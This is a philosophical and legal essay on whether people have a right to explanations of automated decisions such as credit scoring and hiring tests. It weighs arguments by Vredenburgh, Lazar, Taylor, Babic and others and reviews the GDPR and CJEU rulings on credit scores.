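Representation and accountability require people to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh illustrates this with the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. If the commission had simply asked citizens whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many would not have understood the question. American agencies therefore have to publish the reasons for a proposed rule when they ask for comments.

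To exercise agency, people need to know both the rules and causal generalisations about what leads to good outcomes across the population. These generalisations describe the world rather than the model. A counterfactual explanation would tell Ana what would have changed her score, whereas Vredenburgh wants her to learn what tends to make borrowers repay. Teaching people these causes also discourages undesirable gaming. If a university ranking gives points for recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can climb the ranking by building a gym without making its students better off. A university that knows what causes welfare can work on those causes instead.

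But the advice helps Ana only if her score responds to what she improves. Suppose people with savings repay more reliably, but the lender's formula has no term for savings. Ana could save for years and still score 15. Vredenburgh requires lenders to disclose the rules as well, because a scoring system may favour one route to creditworthiness over another. Disclosure is enough when the formula has three terms. If the lender can describe its rules only roughly, Ana may follow sound advice and still be refused.

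Kyle Behm's case raises the question of whether people need explanations or only evidence that something is wrong. Behm had only his "red" score on the personality test and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder from about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Evidence is also easier to produce than an explanation.

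Vredenburgh replies by imagining other people in Kyle's position whose fathers are not lawyers. She thinks most of them would not have complained, because people without expertise often can't see what is objectionable about a particular feature. For example, some employers use credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy. An applicant who discovers that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know what the employer took it to show, or that it is a doubtful guide to trustworthiness. She can't dispute the employer's reason until she knows what it is.

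The credit score example is convincing, but the Behm example is less so, because what others in his position lack could just as well be a lawyer as an explanation. Vredenburgh's full proposal would give them both, since it includes free expert help.

In her view, it is often enough to know how decisions are generally made, so she does not ask decision-makers to reconstruct how they reached each one. For example, Australians who received mistaken welfare debt notices could challenge them once they learned that the government's method assumed a steady income throughout the year. In discrimination cases, motives matter a great deal, but a single decision rarely reveals them, so American regulators look for patterns. If an employer hires members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group, regulators treat that as evidence of discrimination. An employer that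 hires half of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants hires women at 60% of the rate for men, and has to justify its procedure.

The claimants in the Australian example needed only the rule because they already knew their own incomes. Ana may not know that her file contains a namesake's missed payment, so she needs to see the entry as well as the rule. Vredenburgh allows for this because she accepts explanations of why a decision was appropriate in light of the rules, but an explanation of that kind has to be specific to Ana.

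### The dilemma about cost

People can use an explanation only if it is both true and understandable. A simple one may leave out factors that mattered, and a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Decision-makers could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but they would then have to collect extensive data about people and document their decisions in detail. So it seems the right would either not help the people it is meant to protect or burden decision-makers too much.

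Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules, plus free access to experts. She relies on the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing the rules that connect inputs to outputs, knowing how the code implements them, and knowing how the program produced one particular result. Vredenburgh requires only knowledge of the rules. If a model is too complex for anyone to state its rules, engineers can build a simpler model that imitates it and check on new cases whether the two agree. The lender can then keep using the complex model to make decisions and use the simple one to explain them.

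The experts would resemble caseworkers in a welfare office. When Indiana ran a pilot programme to automate welfare eligibility, people received denial notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who deals with many claimants can also notice patterns that no single claimant could see. Vredenburgh thinks this help would be affordable because experts mostly need to know how the institution works, which doesn't change from one claimant to the next.

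The imitation is the weak point. Suppose the simple model agrees with the complex one on 95% of applicants. For one applicant in twenty, the rule in the explanation would then have led to the opposite decision from the one she received. If these are people in unusual circumstances, they may also be the people with most reason to complain. Vredenburgh concedes that some systems may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and that a misleading one can give people an illusion of understanding. For these systems, what decision-makers owe depends on the stakes and on what they are distributing:

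| Decision | What the right requires |
|---|---|
| Low stakes | Nothing |
| High stakes, distributing harms or entitlements | No opaque procedure that leaves people without a chance to understand how to conform to the rules |
| High stakes, distributing benefits | A more abstract explanation, so long as competitors are equally well placed to understand the criteria |

The requirements also vary between societies. If people on low incomes need credit to get an education, lenders owe them more personal explanations. If the government makes banks use a variety of scoring models, any one model matters less, and so does a personal explanation of it.

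Vredenburgh thinks this sorting makes sense of American law, which requires creditors to give their principal reasons for every refusal but requires employers to explain themselves only when there is evidence of discrimination. She treats credit as an entitlement, and says a single credit decision has higher stakes than a single employer's decision about a job application.

If jobs are benefits, employers owe Behm an explanation only after somebody has found evidence of unfairness. But his case was supposed to show that people often can't do much with such evidence. Vredenburgh says explicitly that the case does not show that most hiring decisions require explanations. Under her proposal, the many applicants in Behm's position would report to a free advocate, who would notice the pattern and explain it to them. That could work well for them, but a rejected applicant who is not part of a pattern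 would get very little. The line between entitlements and benefits is also hard to draw. Ana is entitled at most to fair access to credit, not to this loan, and Behm could claim fair access to work in the same sense.

### When the criteria are not known in advance

Cordasco and Véliz object in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). Both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended situations, where decision-makers cannot set their criteria in advance and have to discover them. Cordasco and Véliz find this conflict in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems. They conclude that a duty to give "thick" explanations would make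 decisions systematically worse. Where people are owed such explanations, they base the duty on legality, fairness and trust.

Some hiring fits this description well. Suppose a small firm wants a head of design and expects to choose the most experienced applicant. Then it meets someone with little experience and an original idea, and realises that it needs originality more. If it had to publish its criteria and stick to them so that rejected applicants could check the result, it would hire a worse designer. If it instead gives its reasons afterwards, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the candidate for her originality or her charm.

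The low-skill jobs that Behm applied for seem different. The employers had already chosen the personality test. They could have told him what it measured and why they thought it mattered, and still hired the same people.

Credit is harder to classify, because the lender knows that it wants borrowers who repay but relies on training to find which features predict repayment. Lending is open-ended only if "criteria" means the predictors rather than the goal, and in that sense almost every trained model is open-ended. Even then, training is finished before Ana applies, so a lender with a three-term formula can print it. Doing so conflicts with accuracy only if a model too complex to check predicts repayment better. The lender can measure how much better it is.

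*A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025) finds that the United States, Canada, the European Union, China and Poland already give credit applicants a right to explanation in some circumstances, so lenders can evidently operate under some duty to explain. This doesn't refute Cordasco and Véliz, because a short list of reasons may satisfy the law without being reliable or verifiable in their sense.

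Their objection is weaker against Vredenburgh's high-level descriptions than against a right to a full explanation of each decision. She can also reply that some loss of accuracy may be tolerable. But that loss also harms decision subjects themselves, since a less accurate credit model refuses more people who would have repaid.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests changing the AI's role. It recommends against uses that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but argues that people can use opaque systems in other roles and still explain their decisions. For example, a recruiter could let an opaque program search thousands of CVs for promising candidates she had overlooked, then choose among all the candidates for reasons she can state. This seems a good arrangement where there is enough time and staff, but a lender that automated its decisions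 to save on staff would lose much of the saving.

### Explanations owed to citizens

For Vredenburgh, the right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision is about. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that powerful people and organisations owe explanations primarily to the political community, and sees his argument as complementing hers. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Computer systems concentrate this power. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. If the head of the company that owns it told the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, this could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions.

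Lazar holds that good results are not normally enough to justify such power. Its holders must also use it in the right way, for instance by following public rules and treating like cases alike, and they must have the right to use it. For governing power, that right comes from democratic authorisation. He also argues for a publicity requirement, under which neither condition is met unless citizens can find out whether it is met.

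He illustrates it with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She can't prove she is a constable, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give her any authority. The example supports publicity, but a badge would solve the constable's problem without any explanation of her decisions. Lazar's other condition gives more support to the case for explanations, because citizens can't tell whether officials are following the rules unless they know what rules the officials apply and how.

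The explanations Lazar has in mind cover the rules, the training data, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and who was responsible for the design and on whose authority. They should enable a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the power is legitimate. Lazar does not require a detailed account of how an inscrutable model works internally. He also does not require an explanation of every decision, as long as the decision-maker could provide one if called on, and explaining the system as a whole will often be enough.

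Some people think accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since most patients would prefer a treatment that works better even if nobody knows why. Lazar replies that similar reasoning would favour a wise dictator over a legitimate government. He adds that doctors can verify a treatment in randomised trials, while many predictions about people can't be tested this way. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts he would be rearrested, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. Lenders have a milder version of this problem, because they don't find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

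In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk also wants explanations of whole systems, but thinks Lazar relies too much on established procedural standards. When the UK government cancelled A-level exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, it used an algorithm to predict students' grades, partly from their schools' past results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. According to Pamuk, the algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate against any legally protected group, so it met Lazar's standards. The public still found it unfair. Officials explained how their aim of limiting grade inflation had shaped the design, and protests and two senior resignations followed. Pamuk concludes that governments must justify a system's purpose and its effects on different groups, by standards that citizens decide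 through politics.

This is a little unfair to Lazar, who also wants officials to disclose the value judgements in a system's design so that citizens can object to them. But the case does show that an explanation of the whole system can reveal what thousands of individual explanations might not. A student who learned only why her own grade was low would not have seen how the system affected state schools.

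Pamuk also doubts that advice on how to get a better result always empowers people. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of students whose posts expressed such support. Suppose the department told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had removed certain phrases. Other students could use this information, but only by censoring themselves, and the government would gain power over what they say. Vredenburgh's right gives some protection against this because it includes the reasons for the rule, which students could then dispute.

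The students are also a difficult case for Lazar, since they are not citizens of the country exercising power over them. He says duties of explanation extend to everyone whose freedom a system constrains, but he puts the political community first. If the government explained its policy fully to Congress and told the students nothing, it would have met most of what he requires.

### How far each argument reaches

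Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, note that people often tie the right to explanation to high-stakes decisions. Vredenburgh does so, and Lazar makes his standards much less demanding when the stakes are low. But it is not obvious how to measure the stakes. Rejection by one employer matters little, but rejection by every employer can ruin someone's prospects. If each company considers only its own decision, none owes Behm an explanation. Lazar handles this better, because he also counts the aggregate stakes of a system whose individual decisions are fairly minor.

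The same decision can also matter more to some people than to others. One applicant wants €5,000 for a holiday and another needs it to avoid eviction, and the lender may not know why each wants the money. Basing the duty to explain on the type of decision is simpler, though this means explaining some refusals to people who had little to lose.

Decision subjects may have a claim that doesn't depend on what they could do with an explanation. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe them duties of consideration, and that opaque systems sometimes violate these duties in high-stakes decisions such as loans and parole. This suggests Ana could have a complaint about how the lender treated her application even if she never wanted to borrow again. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a right to an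 explanation in most cases.

The arguments from consent, self-advocacy and legitimacy cover different people:

| | Consent | Self-advocacy | Democratic legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies when | A company needs consent to use someone's data | An institution that people can't avoid makes high-stakes decisions about them | Someone uses high-stakes power to govern |
| Who can demand an explanation | The person who consented | The decision subject | Mainly the political community |
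| Ana, refused a loan | Yes, about the use of her data | Yes | Doubtful |
| A traveller selected for extra screening | Doubtful | Yes, if the stakes are high enough | Yes, but perhaps only through her representatives |
| Someone whose traffic-light answers train a model | Yes, in general terms | No, because nobody is making a decision about her | Only as a citizen, if someone uses the model to govern |

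The argument from consent comes closest to covering people who only supply data. Lazar doubts that consent can justify much power over them, because the data one person agrees to share also reveals things about others who never agreed, and because opting out of digital life requires giving up too much to be a reasonable alternative.

The traveller gains most from the other two arguments, although smugglers could also use a detailed account of the screening rules. Lazar answers worries about gaming by suggesting that the agency can explain itself in confidence to elected representatives. Vredenburgh would have to weigh the loss of security against the benefits of explaining, so the traveller might get only a vague account of the rules, along with an expert who can pursue her complaint.

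In Ana's case, self-advocacy is the strongest of the three arguments. Lazar counts decisions about creditworthiness as exercises of power, but one lender among many hardly governs her. That would change if most lenders bought their scores from a single company, because its formula would then largely determine who in the country could borrow.

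## Arguments that there is no general right to an explanation

Ana has an interest in knowing why the lender refused her, but this doesn't by itself give her a right to know. On Vredenburgh's account, a right must protect the interest better than the alternatives, without placing a burden on decision-makers that they could reasonably reject. Several philosophers think that a right to an explanation fails this test, or that people should ask for something else.

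### Superfluous, impossible or second best

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg consider three versions of the right. The first is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second follows from public reason, the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms that citizens can accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decision-making. They argue that people either don't need such a right, could never get what it promises, or would do better with some other safeguard.

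If the lender has to show Ana the data in her file, she can spot her namesake's missed payment without any explanation of her score. If the lender replaces its formula with a model that nobody can follow, there may be no true explanation to give her. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) likewise describes a persistent gap between what a meaningful right to explanation requires and what machine learning can deliver. An auditor who checked every refusal against the credit records might also correct more mistakes than the applicants would.

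Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to justify a general right.

Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 200 of them by mistake. Auditors and access to files would correct 150 of the mistakes, and only an explanation would help the other 50 people. They make up 0.5% of those refused, but nobody can identify them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the decisions. So the lender has to offer explanations to nearly everyone to reach them. Whether this is too much to ask depends on the cost. With Ana's formula, the lender can print three numbers in the refusal letter for almost nothing. With a more complex model, it might have to rebuild the system.

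Rarity alone therefore doesn't rule out the right. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that a practice can be useful and impose little burden without being a right, and that a legislature can require explanations as sensible policy even if nobody has a moral claim to them. That is true, but if rights depend on interests and burdens, as Vredenburgh thinks, a low burden makes the claim harder to deny. Access to files may also achieve less than it seems. Ana can easily check three entries, but if her file contained 300, she would need to know which had affected the decision.

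Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar matters of social and natural science policy. Vredenburgh can reply that she does not single out computers, since the right she defends also covers opaque bureaucracies. She still has to say why a refused loan calls for an explanation when a new vaccination schedule seems to need only published evidence. A plausible answer is that the lender relied on claims about Ana herself, which she is well placed to check, whereas a vaccination schedule is not based on claims about any particular child. This is a better argument for explaining individual decisions than for explaining whole systems.

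### Asking a formula for its reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, asks what an explanation would have to contain to be worth having. Taylor starts from the idea that people can at least partly explain an event by identifying difference makers, factors without which it would not have happened. Which ones are worth mentioning depends on what the person wants to know. If a mortgage applicant wants to do better next time, it may be enough to hear that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. If she wants to judge whether the rule is fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. A long history might show that people use credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with wealth, in which case the rule could entrench inequality.

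Taylor argues that the applicant now wants a reason explanation, one that gives an agent's own motivation for acting. But a scoring system is not an agent and has no motivations, so asking it for reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud to explain why it rained.

Taylor sees two further problems. First, perhaps nobody can find the difference makers in a complex system. Even if an ideal observer could, that wouldn't help the actual people who need to use them. Second, if institutions had to supply all these reasons, they would face much more scrutiny than bank managers and actuaries ever did. Taylor does not treat this burden as decisive, but thinks it means the case for a right has to be very strong.

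Taylor would therefore judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If they consistently favour the rich or hamper social mobility, that is enough to justify a political response, regardless of how the system produced them. Taylor models this approach on the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

The obvious reply is that Ana can ask the lender for its reasons, even though she can't ask the formula. Similarly, if a branch falls from a street tree, the driver can ask the council why nobody pruned the tree. Taylor allows that a system may have reasons "by proxy", those of the company that uses it, but says that companies usually hide these reasons too. Their secrecy is a weak objection to a right to explanation, because such a right would oblige them to disclose their reasons. Taylor agrees that if a secretive company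 became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons.

It is harder to say what the lender could tell Ana. It can explain why it gave the computer her credit history and why it accepted the weights that training produced. It may not know why credit history predicts repayment, but it can investigate by comparing applicants of similar wealth. If those with long histories default half as often as those with short ones, credit history helps predict repayment even after accounting for wealth. If the two groups default equally often, the lender has been rewarding people for being well off. Either way, its managers have to decide whether to keep using credit history, and they will have reasons for that decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl likewise defend duties of consideration that are both epistemic and practical, so the duties concern what decision-makers find out as well as what they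 do.

The lender's reasons can therefore supply much of the missing explanation, but not when the lender has done no such research and can say only that the model works.

Taylor admits that it is unclear how well judging outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy. This approach is well suited to exposing harm to whole groups, which Ana could never discover from her own refusal. But a lender with few mistaken refusals and no disparities between groups could still have confused her with someone else, and she could not learn from good overall results how to qualify for a loan next year.

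### Justifications in place of explanations

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think a right to a justification is what really matters to decision subjects. They distinguish motivating reasons, which actually lead to an action, from normative reasons, which would justify it. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons. Babic and colleagues think they produce rationalisations instead, because they fit a simpler account to one person's result after the fact and may need a different account for the next person. In their view, these methods provide normative reasons at most, and usually poor ones, because an automated approximation does not reliably reflect moral considerations.

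Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models for critical decisions, but they doubt that simple models can replace the complex ones that now process images, text and health records. They argue that these complex models deserve trust if they are reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain them.

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust something without understanding it, and give paracetamol as an example. People have trusted it for decades because they trust clinical trials and the agencies that review them, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs by factors everyone accepts, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

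The red sports car example supports the case for explanations better than the case against them. The patients lose trust because they learn something true and damaging. If a black-box model had hidden the same rule, owners of red sports cars would have lost their places without knowing it. Auditors who looked only at outcomes would have missed the rule unless they thought to compare patients by the cars they drive. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that understanding can be enough to cause distrust. Someone wondering whether to challenge a decision needs an explanation largely to learn whether there is reason to distrust it.

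#### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues illustrate what a justification involves with the case of Tom, whom an algorithm has placed 57th in a queue of 100 people for a kidney. The first 50 people are all White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The other 50, including Tom, are all Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. To justify Tom's place, someone would have to consider how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many good years it would give him compared with the others. They might also insist that race must never count, whatever the consequences. It is hard to see how these grounds could justify Tom's place.

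Babic and colleagues add that the hospital's decision might be justifiable if it had drawn lots and if a neutral procedure is what matters. But a hospital that defends a decision by its procedure has to give a true account of how it actually made the decision. Tom should not take the hospital's word that it drew lots, because a fair draw would put all 50 White patients ahead of all 50 Black patients only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

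In another of their examples, doctors in a flu outbreak decide to treat the sickest patients, then discover that Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say that this disparity may not undermine the rule if the White patients really were sicker, but may well undermine it if the illness was harder to detect in Black patients. To find out which is true, somebody has to investigate how the system detects sickness, which means explaining the system at least in part.

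#### The analogy with appeals

Babic and colleagues compare a justification to the work of an American appeals court. The appeals judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to discover what actually motivated her. Even if the trial judge secretly favours the police, her bias makes no legal difference as long as her stated reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues mention a bribe as an extreme exception.

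For Ana, the exceptions may be the cases that matter. Suppose the lender refused her because her file wrongly listed her namesake's missed payment, and an employee later justifies the refusal by citing her short credit history. This sounds reasonable, so she has no reason to look for a false entry, but without that entry she would have scored 30 and got the loan. A justification protects her from this only if it uses the facts that produced her refusal, in which case it includes a specific explanation.

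So a right to a justification works better as an addition to a right to explanation than as a replacement for it. Ana wants to know why one missed payment should cancel out €25,000 of income, and no post hoc method can show her that. Babic and colleagues want people to write the justifications, because they doubt that machines can weigh competing values. They do not expect one for every prediction. No one would need to justify each trade made by a high-speed share-trading program. A patient refused scarce medical care might have a right to a justification, and for decisions in between, people could apply for one. Babic and colleagues also point out that when decision-makers have to defend their decisions, others can challenge the reasons they give.

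### Which decisions need explaining

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to give a reason when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks it is as misguided to require that AI be explicable in everything it does as it would be to require this of children. For example, he describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators. Robbins thinks people should judge the program by its accuracy alone.

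Robbins opposes a general principle of explicability but sides with Ana. He argues that a loan refusal needs an explanation, so lenders should not let opaque machine learning make that decision. In his view, the explanation is mainly for the lender's staff, because they know whether a given ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. Applicants might also need it to contest a mistake or improve their chances, but he treats these as separate goals.

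Babic and colleagues present their proposal as a way of doing what Robbins suggests, but Robbins differs from them on an important point. He imagines a chess player who makes the best possible move because it makes the board look balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should take the player's advice about the next one. Similarly, an algorithm that flags a dangerous criminal because of his race reaches the right answer on an unacceptable basis. A judge can discover this only from an explanation of what actually contributed to the result.

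Robbins also thinks that explainable machine learning leads to a catch-22. An explanation is useful for checking a decision only if someone already knows which considerations are acceptable. But then, he argues, the lender could write those considerations into ordinary code and would not need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that people may know which considerations should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school could decide to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and still use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

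Ana's lender is in this position, since it can approve three features and let training find the weights. The answer is less convincing for a model with thousands of features. If the hour when applicants fill in the form helps to predict repayment, the lender has to decide whether it is acceptable to consider it, and an explanation can only alert the lender to that question.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

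Ana's lender might object that its loan officers never explained their decisions very well either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Zerilli and colleagues review evidence that much human decision-making also has serious transparency problems, and they do not think AI is generally much worse.

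In 2022, The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues that tested how well people think they understand human decisions. The researchers conclude that people "delude" themselves that they understand human decision-makers, and warn that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate humans could harm social welfare. As The Psychologist notes, their warning depends on the algorithms being more accurate.

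Even if people are as opaque as machines, the comparison can support a right to an explanation, because perhaps loan officers should explain their decisions better too. Anyone who accepts Vredenburgh's argument can say this without applying a double standard.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) gives two arguments for a double standard of transparency and specifies two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

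It also seems reasonable, on practical grounds, to expect better evidence about a machine's decisions than about a person's, because the evidence is easier to get and more people depend on it. The lender can run Ana's application again without the missed payment and see whether the result changes, but it can't make a loan officer forget the payment and decide afresh. If one formula makes all the lender's decisions, a mistake in it affects every applicant in the same circumstances. One officer's quirks affect only the people he deals with, although many officers may share a prejudice.

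The double-standard objection is also hard to reconcile with Taylor's objection. If a scoring system is so unlike a person that it makes no sense to ask for its reasons, it is not obvious that a standard designed for people should apply to it.

### Whether accurate systems lead to better decisions

Several philosophers argue that opaque systems can be justified by their results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes three versions of this argument. London warns that if doctors choose an explainable system over a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Krishnan argues that auditors can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, without an explanation of the model. Durán and Jongsma require a system to be reliable, by which they mean more than a good test score.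 A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail their standard even if it did well in tests, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Buijsman replies to these philosophers that even if only outcomes matter, an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people often decide how to use its output. They may ignore good advice, as in an experiment where a program that was right 86% of the time did not improve people's judgements of hotel reviews. They may also stop paying attention, as when professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate system.

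These failures do not show that explanations would help, and Buijsman concedes that the usual methods help little or not at all. He thinks this is because they do not produce understanding. His evidence is that people who see such explanations are no better at predicting what the system will do. A few researchers have reduced overreliance with explanations designed to make the system's answers easier to check.

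His interpretation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because he can say that any explanation that fails did not produce understanding. A fair test would first establish that some participants understand the system, for example by asking them to predict its results, and then compare their decisions with those of people who don't. Researchers could do this with a formula as simple as Ana's.

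Buijsman has a stronger argument about correcting mistakes, which applies even if no employee reviews the decision. Someone who thinks her data is wrong needs only to see the data. But Ana might accept every entry in her file and still think the lender drew the wrong conclusion from it, and she can't argue against the lender's reasoning without knowing it. Developers need to understand mistakes too. They can easily guess why Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but most errors are subtler, and Buijsman thinks explanations could lead to more targeted repairs. He admits this may be partly wishful thinking, because even when developers understand a fault, they have few ways to fix it other than retraining the model.

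Buijsman acknowledges that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He would still object to it because people should be able to steer their own lives and challenge individual decisions. He proposes keeping opaque systems separate from the decisions that need explaining.

He gives the example of a health insurance company that lets a program pay any claim with a high enough score. Employees assess the remaining claims without the program's help and pay a sizeable share of them. Every customer whose claim is rejected can therefore ask a person who knows why. Ana's lender could do the same, with a computer approving some loans and people deciding the rest. It could then use a very complex model for the approvals. This would also satisfy Robbins, since no opaque system would refuse anyone.

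Ana would still depend on the officer's honesty and self-knowledge. If he refused her on a hunch and then looked for a respectable reason, his explanation would be no more faithful than a bad post hoc explanation of a model.

### What experiments could settle

No experiment can show whether Ana has a claim to know the lender's grounds even if the knowledge would change nothing, or whether a fair procedure matters apart from its results. That a formula has no motives is also a conceptual point, which doesn't depend on how well engineers can analyse it. But the case against a right to explanation also relies on factual claims, and researchers could test them:

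| Claim | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Only an explanation would expose the mistake in a few rare cases (*No right to an explanation*) | Show all refused applicants their files, give a random half an explanation as well, and compare how many mistakes each group uncovers |
| Difference makers may be unavailable in complex systems (Taylor) | Change the features that an explanation names and see whether the result changes as it predicts |
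| Post hoc methods do not reveal what moved the model (Babic and colleagues) | Apply them to models whose workings the researchers already know |
| AI is not generally much more opaque than people (Zerilli and colleagues) | Give loan officers applications that differ in one respect, and compare their decisions with the reasons they state |
| Understanding a system leads to better decisions (Buijsman) | Compare people who can predict the system's results with people who can't |

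The results would not always settle the argument. If explanations uncovered 50 more mistakes among 10,000 loan refusals, Karlan and Kugelberg could still call such mistakes rare, and a defender of the right could still say that 50 people had been wrongly refused loans.

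## What laws and courts require

A lender in the European Union must by law explain to Ana why it refused her, even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right that she has no moral claim to an explanation. However, statutes and court rulings cannot make a black-box model easier to explain.

### The words of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Four of its articles and one passage of its preamble deal with automated decisions:

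| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | A company collects data from her | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about their significance and expected consequences |
| Article 14 | A company gets data about her from someone else | The same |
| Article 15 | She asks | The same, and access to her data |
| Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions for contracts, statutes and explicit consent |
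| Recital 71 | The same decisions | Safeguards, including an explanation of the decision |

Under Article 22, a lender that relies on the exception for contracts or consent must let the applicant give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues replied that the legislators had decided against one. They noted that the European Parliament had proposed listing an explanation among the safeguards in the article, but the final text mentions one only in the recital. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 require information before there is a decision, when it can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they inferred that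 it requires nothing more, even though Ana can invoke it after she is refused.

Selbst and Powles started from the word "meaningful". They argued that information is meaningful to Ana only if it helps her use her other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. A general description of credit scoring would not tell her what to contest. The text alone supports either this reading, which gives Article 22 some practical force, or that of Wachter and colleagues, which better explains why the article's list of safeguards omits explanations.

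### When a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has since settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells banks and other businesses forecasts of how likely people are to pay their debts. According to the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to share her data and erase entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

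If the court had accepted that answer, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain, because it had not made the decision. The bank had made the decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score itself as a decision. Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that a score meets these conditions if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal commentary, noted that much depended on this finding. The judgment sets no percentage threshold for "draws strongly", so an agency whose customers often overrule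 its scores could still argue that it makes no decision.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Agencies therefore may not produce a score that counts as a decision unless one of the exceptions covers it.

Ana's lender calculates her score itself and acts on it without human review, so the lender is clearly responsible for explaining the decision to her. If the lender bought scores from an agency and followed them almost every time, she could demand an explanation from the agency.

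### The phone contract for €10 a month

The second case was about what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In 2019 the court ruled against the agency, finding that this explanation did not enable CK to understand her score. She then applied to have the judgment enforced. The City Council of Vienna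 refused because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since losing.

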